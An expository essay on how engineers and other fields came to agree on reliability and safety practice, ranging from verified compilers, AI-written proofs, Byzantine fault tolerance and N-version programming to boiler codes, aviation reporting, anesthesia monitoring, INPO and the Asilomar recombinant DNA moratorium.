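De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had asked for objective evidence, which took about thirty years to arrive. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues described Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had produced incorrect code without warning.

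One of the compilers that Csmith tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in the unproved parts. After the developers fixed them, Csmith ran for six years of processor time and found no more incorrect code. CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs that the Csmith team found in every other compiler. The comparison is direct because the same tool tested both proved and unproved compilers.

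CompCert's designers had an unusually clear goal, because a compiled program should behave as its source code specifies. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied harder cases in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, although each system had a machine-checked proof. None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some could crash a server or make it return wrong answers. Similarly, the Bluetooth proof had failed because it described something slightly different from what the devices did.

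The other obstacle was the amount of work a proof required. The best-known proved operating-system kernel is seL4, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in *seL4* (2009). It has about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly two person-years to design and write. The proof that the code meets its specification took about 20 more, including time spent building tools, or around half a working day for every line of code. It ran to some 200,000 lines. Even so, the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

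### When AI writes the proofs

Language models are now taking over much of the work of writing proofs. They suit this work because a proof assistant rejects any wrong step, so nobody has to trust the model. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% in Lean, which leaves more of it to the author. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a lot since then.

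Larger programs followed. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how Anthropic's Claude had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. That April the researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested the new library with many malformed files. He found no memory errors in the proved code, but he found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash an unproved part of the library. As in Fonseca's study, the bugs were outside the proof.

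The theorem itself also leaves something out. A "compressor" that copied every file unchanged would always give back the original, and would be useless.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make program proof mainstream, and that the difficulty would move to writing the specification. Models can draft specifications too, but De Millo and his coauthors argued in 1979 that checking a program against a specification is worthwhile only if the two have independent origins. If one model writes both from the same misunderstanding of what a customer wants, the proof will succeed even though the program is wrong.

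## How did computer engineers agree on what it means to tolerate errors?

A proof that a program is correct assumes that the machine running it works. In the early 1950s that assumption was risky, because computers depended on thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on the problem in January 1952, and the lectures were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

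Von Neumann stated the question precisely. If each part of a machine gives the wrong output with some fixed probability, can a designer arrange the parts so that the machine's final answer is wrong no more often than a chosen limit?

### Voting in threes

One method is to run three copies of a machine and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy is right with probability r, the copies fail independently, and the device that counts the votes never fails. All three copies are right with probability r³, and exactly two are right with probability 3r²(1 − r). The chance that the vote gives the right answer is therefore

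r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If each copy is right 90% of the time, this comes to 2.43 − 1.458, or 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 2.8%. Voting helps only when r is above one half. If each copy is right 40% of the time, the result is 0.48 − 0.128, or 0.352, which is worse than using one copy.

In practice the vote counter can fail too. Von Neumann assumed that it failed as often as any other part, and found that voting couldn't keep errors under control if parts failed more than one time in six. His full construction needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time. Even then, the final answer couldn't be more reliable than the last part to handle it.

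He got around this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires, so that no single part determined the result. He estimated that a machine with 2,500 tubes, built from parts that failed one time in 200, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called such methods impractical with the technology of the day, but he had shown that the answer to his question was yes.

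All of this assumed that parts fail independently. Von Neumann wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume that they don't, but he used the simpler assumption.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers went on to develop many ways of coping with unreliable parts, but they didn't share a language for discussing these methods. According to *Dependability and Fault-Tolerance*, people who worked on real-time systems, security and other specialties each had their own "lingo".

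In 1980 two professional groups formed a joint committee to agree on terms. One was part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and the other was Working Group 10.4, which the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) set up that October. Members presented seven position papers in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie combined the ideas in 1985. A book followed in 1992 with the text in five languages. The fullest version is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which Laprie wrote with Algirdas Avižienis, Carl Landwehr and Brian Randell, who had edited the reports of the NATO software conferences.

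The central terms in this work are fault, error and failure. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose a programmer writes software for a library and forgets about leap years. The missing rule is a fault. It may lie dormant for years, but on February 29, 2028, the software records the date as March 1, which is an error. If the library is closed and the clock corrects itself overnight, there is no failure. But if someone borrows a book for a week, the receipt gives the due date as March 8 instead of March 7, and the system has failed. The wrong due date may then act as a fault in another system, such as one that calculates fines.

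These distinctions help engineers say where they are intervening. A tester who finds the missing rule is removing a fault. A designer who has the software check its date against two other clocks is practicing fault tolerance, because the fault remains but the error no longer leads to a failure. The same terms apply to a burnt-out chip, a programmer's mistake and a deliberate attack, so specialists in reliability and security could compare their methods.

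Avižienis and colleagues published the 2004 paper 24 years after the joint committee was formed, and described it as an attempt to document "a minimum consensus". They thought the field still hadn't agreed on how to measure dependability. International standards defined the word differently, and people kept coining terms such as "survivability" for what Avižienis and colleagues considered the same idea. They gave no evidence that the shared vocabulary made computers more reliable. That would be hard to show, because engineers can use a glossary to describe a solution but not to check whether it works.

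### The Byzantine generals

In 1980, the year the committee formed, Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* posed a problem that other researchers could start working on immediately. Engineers had generally assumed that a system of three computers could tolerate a faulty one, because the other two would outvote it. But this works only if the computers all count the same votes. A broken clock might tell one computer that it is 1:00 and another that it is 2:00. The paper showed that a part that sends conflicting information like this can make any traditional method that uses three computers fail.

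The same three researchers retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

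- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Suppose one of three generals is a traitor. The commander tells Anna to attack, but the other lieutenant, Boris, tells her that his own order was to retreat. Boris may be lying about a loyal commander's order, in which case Anna must attack to meet the second condition. Or the commander may be a traitor who sent each of them a different order. Anna receives the same messages in both cases, so she must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Boris must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. If a traitorous commander tells Anna to attack and Boris to retreat, they both obey, which breaks the first condition.

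Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, and then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the commander's order still has two votes out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same list of orders, so they make the same decision.

In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven. To see why, suppose that 3f generals were enough. Three generals could then act out the method, each playing the parts of f of them. One traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would work for three generals, which is impossible. (Signatures that nobody can forge change the result. Boris can't invent an order from the commander, and three generals are enough to handle one traitor.)

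Lamport recalls in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that he wrote the paper mainly to give the problem its new name. He had first thought of calling the generals Albanian, but a colleague pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might take offense.

In 1982, when the problem still had at least three names, Dolev and colleagues improved on the methods in five earlier papers. Researchers didn't need to agree on a name because anyone could check a proposed method against the two conditions. This fits Kuhn's account of how fields converge, since the 1980 paper supplied both a puzzle and a solution to build on.

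A designer can use the bound to work out how many computers are needed to tolerate a given number of faulty ones, but not to predict how many will be faulty at the same time. If all four computers run the same program, one bug can make them all wrong at once.

### Twenty-seven programs

One way to avoid this is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and let the programs vote on the result. The idea dates back to at least 1834, when the writer Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", which then meant people. Avižienis and a colleague proposed the modern version, called N-version programming, in the 1970s. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310 airliner. Some advocates even suggested that voting would make it safe to buy programs by mail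 order from hobbyists.

These hopes depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately but from the same specification, and each of their 27 programs had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked program.

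Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The programmers had tended to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers.

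Avižienis and his former students objected strongly. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Avižienis as writing that the results measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. His group had run its own experiment with six programs, and only two of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs were identical.

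Knight and Leveson replied that this counted the wrong thing. A vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. The vocabulary that Avižienis was helping to develop distinguishes faults from failures, but it didn't prevent the dispute. They also noted that their most experienced real-time programmer had made several of the same mistakes as the students. One of the critics took part in a later NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used methods close to those the critics favored. It also found that failures weren't independent.

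Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence, but voting still helped in their experiment. Voting in threes cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about seventeenfold. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut it several hundredfold. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and that designers of life-critical systems should wait for more evidence.

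That evidence may be impossible to get for the most demanding systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming they are independent. A team that needs less than one failure in a billion hours can't test for that long.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. Different combinations of AI model, coding tool and programming language produced 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all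 three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

Majority voting among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that had failed more than 10,000 times. When at least two of the three programs shared the geometry mistake, voting couldn't correct it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

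Redundancy therefore protects a system only to the extent that its errors have separate causes. This is also true of hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Hardware engineers search for such common causes and change their designs to remove them, and Knight and Leveson thought programmers might need to do the same.

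### The quantum threshold

Researchers faced von Neumann's question again in the 1990s, with quantum computers. These machines store information in qubits, which in a leading Google processor typically hold it for less than a tenth of a millisecond. Quantum error correction, invented in 1995, spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the computer can detect and correct errors in some of them. But the extra qubits also make errors, and if they make too many, the correction adds more errors than it removes.

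In 1996 researchers proved the threshold theorem. As *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) explains, a quantum computer can run computations of any length as reliably as its designers want, provided that the error rates of its parts are all below a certain threshold. For the surface code, a popular method that arranges qubits in a flat grid, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

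(p / p_threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate and d, the code distance, measures the size of the grid. Each time d rises by two, the logical error rate is multiplied by p / p_threshold, so it halves if the physical error rate is half the threshold and doubles if the physical error rate is twice the threshold. The number of qubits needed grows quickly, from 17 at distance 3 to 49 at distance 5 and 97 at distance 7.

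This gave the field a target it could measure. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) calls the threshold a "minimum experimental benchmark". Theorists looked for methods with higher thresholds while experimenters made better qubits. Early methods that let qubits interact only with their neighbors had thresholds of 0.001% or lower, which required error rates far below what hardware could achieve. The surface code was much more tolerant of errors, and simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put its threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per operation.

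Google's team reported reaching the target in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), 28 years after the proof. Each increase of two in code distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest logical qubit used 101 physical qubits, including four for removing a particular kind of error, and lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) cites a second below-threshold experiment, which used microwaves to suppress the same kind of error.

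The Google team also ran a simpler code at much larger distances to look for rarer problems. The logical error rate fell as expected at first, but leveled off at about one error in ten billion cycles. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit around 30 neighboring qubits at once, and the team didn't know why.

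## How did accidents turn into norms in engineering and medicine?

Engineers can study a quantum processor's failures by running it longer, but the people who built steam boilers, flew airliners, gave anesthetics and ran nuclear plants learned much of what they know from accidents, many of them fatal. Boiler makers took most of a century to agree on rules, while American nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate within nine months of a single accident.

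### Why boilers exploded

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher-pressure ones because he expected them to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines and put them on boats. Nancy Leveson describes what followed in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that would melt if a boiler overheated. But they didn't understand what happened inside a boiler, and they assumed that operators would be careful. Some operators put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, mentions a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four floors of workers.

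Steamboat crews and engineers had several theories about why boilers exploded. One was that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen ignited. Another was that fresh water flashed into steam when it entered an overheated boiler. In 1830, after an explosion killed about 60 people at Memphis, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia craftsmen and scientists, to test these theories. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the investigators watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to hot steam lowered the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, as a sudden one could. In 1836 the institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties.

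Better knowledge didn't lead to agreement. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers saw it until the government circulated long extracts in 1849. Many politicians thought owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said he had never had an accident in all his travels and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

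Steamboat owners could ignore the Franklin Institute's solution and still sell tickets, so solving the puzzle had less effect than one would expect from Kuhn's account. Kuhn was writing about scientists, who lose their audience if they ignore a good solution.

### Two steamboat laws

Congress finally acted in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The law required two inspections a year but didn't specify what inspectors should look for. An inspector's only pay for the work was $5 a visit from the boat's owner, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

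A second law, in 1852, put inspectors on the government's payroll and set their duties. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks during this test instead of exploding. The law also capped working pressure at 110 psi, required a locked, tamper-proof safety valve, and let inspectors license engineers.

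*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimated how far people traveled on western riverboats each year to test whether the laws worked. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. In 1853, the first full year after the second law, there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 predicted from the earlier trend. In 1860 the rate was again 2.2, but the trend predicted only 3.7.

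However, the rate had already been falling for decades, from about 80 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825 to fewer than 6 in 1851. Much of this came from small mechanical improvements. Early boats, for example, pumped water into the boiler with power from the main shaft, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did, and the boiler could run low while passengers boarded. A separate pump, which crews called the "doctor", solved this problem. It became common shortly before the 1852 law, so it may explain some of the drop attributed to the law. Langlois and colleagues checked for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850 and found none, which supports the view that the law had its own effect.

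### Insurers and states on land

The steamboat laws didn't apply to factories. In Britain, 104 recorded explosions of boilers on land killed 209 people in the 1840s, and 483 killed 710 in the 1860s, though some of the increase came from better records and more boilers. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester to inspect its members' boilers, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies began to offer inspections with their policies four years later.

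Bartrip finds that these inspectors did good work but saw fewer than 20% of boilers in 1870. Owners who signed up were often the careful ones already. If an inspector found a dangerous boiler, the insurer could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept the boiler running anyway. Workers could rarely win damages from an employer, and a boiler maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Private inspectors lobbied against compulsory inspection, and the committee rejected it in 1871, under a chairman who sat on the Manchester association's own committee.

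British deaths from boiler explosions still fell, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 in 1885, while the number of boilers grew rapidly. Bartrip suggests several possible causes, including stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and an 1880 law on employers' liability, but can't separate their effects. In her essay for IEEE PSES, Leveson instead credits Britain's enforcement of high standards, and points out that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States. Her explanation fits the dates badly, because Parliament didn't require factories to have their boilers examined regularly until 1901, after deaths had been falling for about thirty years.

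The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the leading American boiler insurer, opened in 1866. Fitch explains in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that boiler insurers spent about half their premiums on inspection, because preventing explosions cost less than paying for them. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found about 1.69 million defects, somewhat more than a tenth of them dangerous. According to Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, the boiler manufacturers' association adopted the Hartford's standards. But no law required anyone to follow the standards, and many boiler owners had no insurance. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports 159 explosions in 1880, and by the late 1890s there was about one a day.

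On March 10, 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The boiler had a crack under a seam where two plates overlapped, and no inspector could have seen it. Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which restricted such seams. Other states began writing their own rules, and manufacturers might have to build a different boiler for each state. In 1911 Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), proposed a common code. ASME chose a former member of the Massachusetts board to chair the code committee.

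The first edition, dated 1914 and issued in 1915, turned "safe pressure" into something an inspector could calculate. For the cylindrical shell of a boiler, the rule was

maximum pressure = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

Here S is the strength of the steel in psi, t is the thickness of the plate in inches, E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, R is the boiler's inside radius in inches, and F is a safety factor, normally 5. A boiler 44 inches across, made of half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 psi and a seam 80% as strong as the plate, could run at 22,000 / 110, or 200 psi. With this safety factor, the boiler should withstand about five times that pressure, which leaves room for undetected flaws. A manufacturer and an inspector could now settle a disagreement about a boiler by measuring it.

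Not everyone welcomed the ASME boiler code. Railroad managers wanted different inspection rules for locomotives. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. ASME couldn't force Parker to follow the code, but states could, and ASME says 49 of the 50 have since written parts of it into law. In 1919 the states' chief inspectors formed a national board so that a boiler approved in one state could be sold in another.

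ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding. It is hard to tell how much of that record is due to the code, because steel and welding improved over the same decades and electric motors replaced many factory engines. The evidence is slightly better for locomotives, which federal officials began to regulate separately a few years before 1916. Fitch noted fewer locomotive explosions within a year or two, but gave no figures.

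### Reporting mistakes to someone harmless

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they thought this meant they could descend immediately. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew had told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

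The FAA responded in April 1975 by asking pilots to report such mistakes. But the FAA could suspend their licenses, so pilots had good reason to keep quiet. That August the FAA agreed to let NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. *Flying* calls NASA the "broker". The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns.

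The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* also sets out conditions for giving pilots limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still record a violation but won't impose a fine or suspension. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years. It therefore most encourages reports from pilots who have made an honest mistake and suspect that the FAA already knows about it.

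*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* says that the number of reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots. The increase shows that pilots trusted the system, or at least valued the immunity, but it doesn't show that flying became safer. If twice as many pilots report landing on the wrong runway, they may be making the mistake more often or just admitting it more often. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* therefore advises caution about statistics based on the number of reports.

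The system also has to get its warnings to someone who will act on them, and an evaluation by the FAA and NASA found that its process for sending alerts needed improvement. Airline accident rates fell substantially in the following decades, but it is hard to tell how much the reporting system contributed because there was no comparison group without it. In response to the same crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and this alone probably prevented many similar accidents.

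### Teaching captains to listen

In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of one, a senior KLM instructor, had started his takeoff without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain said it was, and the engineer didn't press the point. In December 1978 a United airliner circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. His crew mentioned the falling fuel level but never insisted that he land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

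Both aircraft were working properly apart from the landing gear, and on each one someone besides the captain had noticed the danger. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a training program in 1981. The method became known as crew resource management. It teaches junior crew members to state a concern plainly and repeat it, and it teaches captains to ask for their views. Crews practice this in simulators. The FAA made the training compulsory for airlines during the 1990s.

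The evidence that training changes behavior is fairly good. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better in simulators. A 2008 analysis of 16 studies, led by Paul O'Connor, found large effects on attitudes and behavior. Neither review could establish whether accidents had become less common. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that a fair comparison would need an enormous number of flights, and once the FAA required the training, no untrained American airline crews were left to compare.

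Pilots often cite United Flight 232 as evidence that crew training works. In 1989 one of the plane's engines broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which were designed so that no single failure would leave the pilots without controls. With help from an instructor who was aboard as a passenger, the crew steered by varying the power of the other two engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The captain, Alfred Haynes, credited the training. He was in a good position to judge, but he couldn't know what an untrained crew would have done.

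### Watching the patient

Anesthesiologists borrowed a research method from aviation. During the Second World War, American psychologists had asked pilots to describe specific times when something nearly went wrong. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, did the same with 47 anesthesiologists and published the results with colleagues in 1978. Of the 359 preventable incidents they described, 82% involved human error and only 14% involved an obvious equipment failure. The incidents included breathing tubes coming loose and people picking up the wrong syringe. A loose tube can cause brain damage within minutes, but it is easy to reconnect if someone notices in time.

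The pressure to act on this came largely from the malpractice insurer that Harvard's teaching hospitals shared. Anesthesiologists were about 3% of the doctors it covered but accounted for around 12% of its payouts. A committee led by John Eichhorn reviewed the claims and concluded that better monitoring would have prevented most of the accidents.

The committee deliberately kept its standards basic. The hospitals adopted them in 1985 and published them in 1986. Someone qualified had to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. An alarm had to sound if the breathing tube came loose. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in October 1986. A doctor who ignored the standards and injured a patient would have had trouble defending this in court, even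 though the standards weren't law.

Eichhorn counted severe accidents among relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. There were 10 among 757,000 patients before the standards, or one in 75,700, and one among 244,000 afterwards. The drop is large, but there were so few accidents that it could be due to chance. If the standards had made no difference, one or none of the 11 accidents would still have fallen in the later period about one time in five. Eichhorn had also helped to write the standards, and monitoring equipment and drugs were improving anyway.

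The pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, got a much more rigorous test. The American society made it a standard part of monitoring in 1990. *Pulse Oximetry does not reduce post-operative complications* (Moller, Pedersen and colleagues, 1991) reported on a Danish trial that randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have an oximeter or not. Doctors using oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often, but about 10% of patients with oximeters had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without. Most of the anesthesiologists still said the device made them feel more secure.

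Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, judges that the trials of oximeters were large enough to show a reduction in complications. That is true of common complications, such as infections and heart trouble after surgery. It isn't true of the disasters Eichhorn had counted. At the old Harvard rate, one would expect about 0.3 of them among all 20,802 patients. Even a device that prevented every such accident would have left no visible trace in the results. So the trial gives good reason to doubt that oximeters improve ordinary recovery, and almost no information about whether they prevent catastrophes. (Cochrane adds that the trials took place in countries with high standards of care, and that oximeters may help more elsewhere.)

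Estimates of overall progress also differ widely. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that anesthesia deaths had fallen from two in 10,000 operations in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. Robert Lagasse, an anesthesiologist, examined deaths at two groups of New York hospitals in the 1990s and put the rate at about one in 13,000. Sicker patients and disagreements about which deaths to blame on the anesthetic each explain part of the gap. Surgery probably did become safer, but the most famous estimate of the improvement isn't reliable.

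### Nuclear plants inspect one another

Like the TWA crash, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 came after a similar near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they realized their mistake in time. Engineers at the company that had designed both plants wanted to warn other operators, but the warning never went out. At Three Mile Island the same kind of valve stuck open, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

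A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons, but its main tool is peer inspection. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

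INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the heads of the other companies at an annual meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers who know it. The other executives have reason to care, because another serious accident anywhere might turn the public and the government against every plant in the country. Joseph Rees titled his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament, and he considers INPO a surprising success for self-governance. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

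Performance improved. In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the early 1990s it did so fewer than twice a year. Plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned shutdowns strain equipment and give operators more chances to make mistakes, so having fewer of them is good for safety. But they also cost money, so owners would have wanted to reduce them anyway. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after 1979, and no figures isolate INPO's contribution.

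The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows what INPO could do when a company didn't listen. A chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert records that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. INPO kept pressing the owner, Philadelphia Electric, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to close. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management. Within months the company's chairman and president had both left. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

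INPO's inspectors were good at their job, since they had identified the problem more than two years before the regulator acted. But INPO's disapproval became decisive only when the plant was losing money every day under a government order. Rees concluded something similar from his interviews, that the industry's self-governance works because the NRC backs it.

Having both INPO and the NRC doesn't guarantee that either will spot a danger. In 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, where a valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in its lid. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's resident inspectors had caught it.

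## What did biologists agree at Asilomar, and did it work?

In 1974 molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments before the work had hurt anyone, whereas boiler makers, airlines and nuclear companies adopted many of their safety rules after serious accidents. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast, the biologists agreed on rules for resuming the experiments.

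### From one canceled experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg wanted to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, in this case two unrelated species. His student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That summer she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people and phoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he gave up the experiment.

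Pollack's worry had some basis. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that when Berg later had his laboratory staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, so they had evidently been exposed to the virus. Nobody had fallen ill.

One laboratory's restraint mattered less once the technique became easy. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a simple way to join almost any two pieces of DNA. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), got recombinant DNA to multiply inside bacteria. Berg said this "made it possible for anybody to do anything."

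Boyer announced the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, and the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In the resulting letter, Singer and Soll (1973), who had chaired the meeting, warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem, and the academy chose Berg to lead it.

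In July 1974 the committee published its own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already have. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, for instance inside bacteria. This moratorium, or agreed temporary halt, was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The letter conceded that nobody had demonstrated any danger, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

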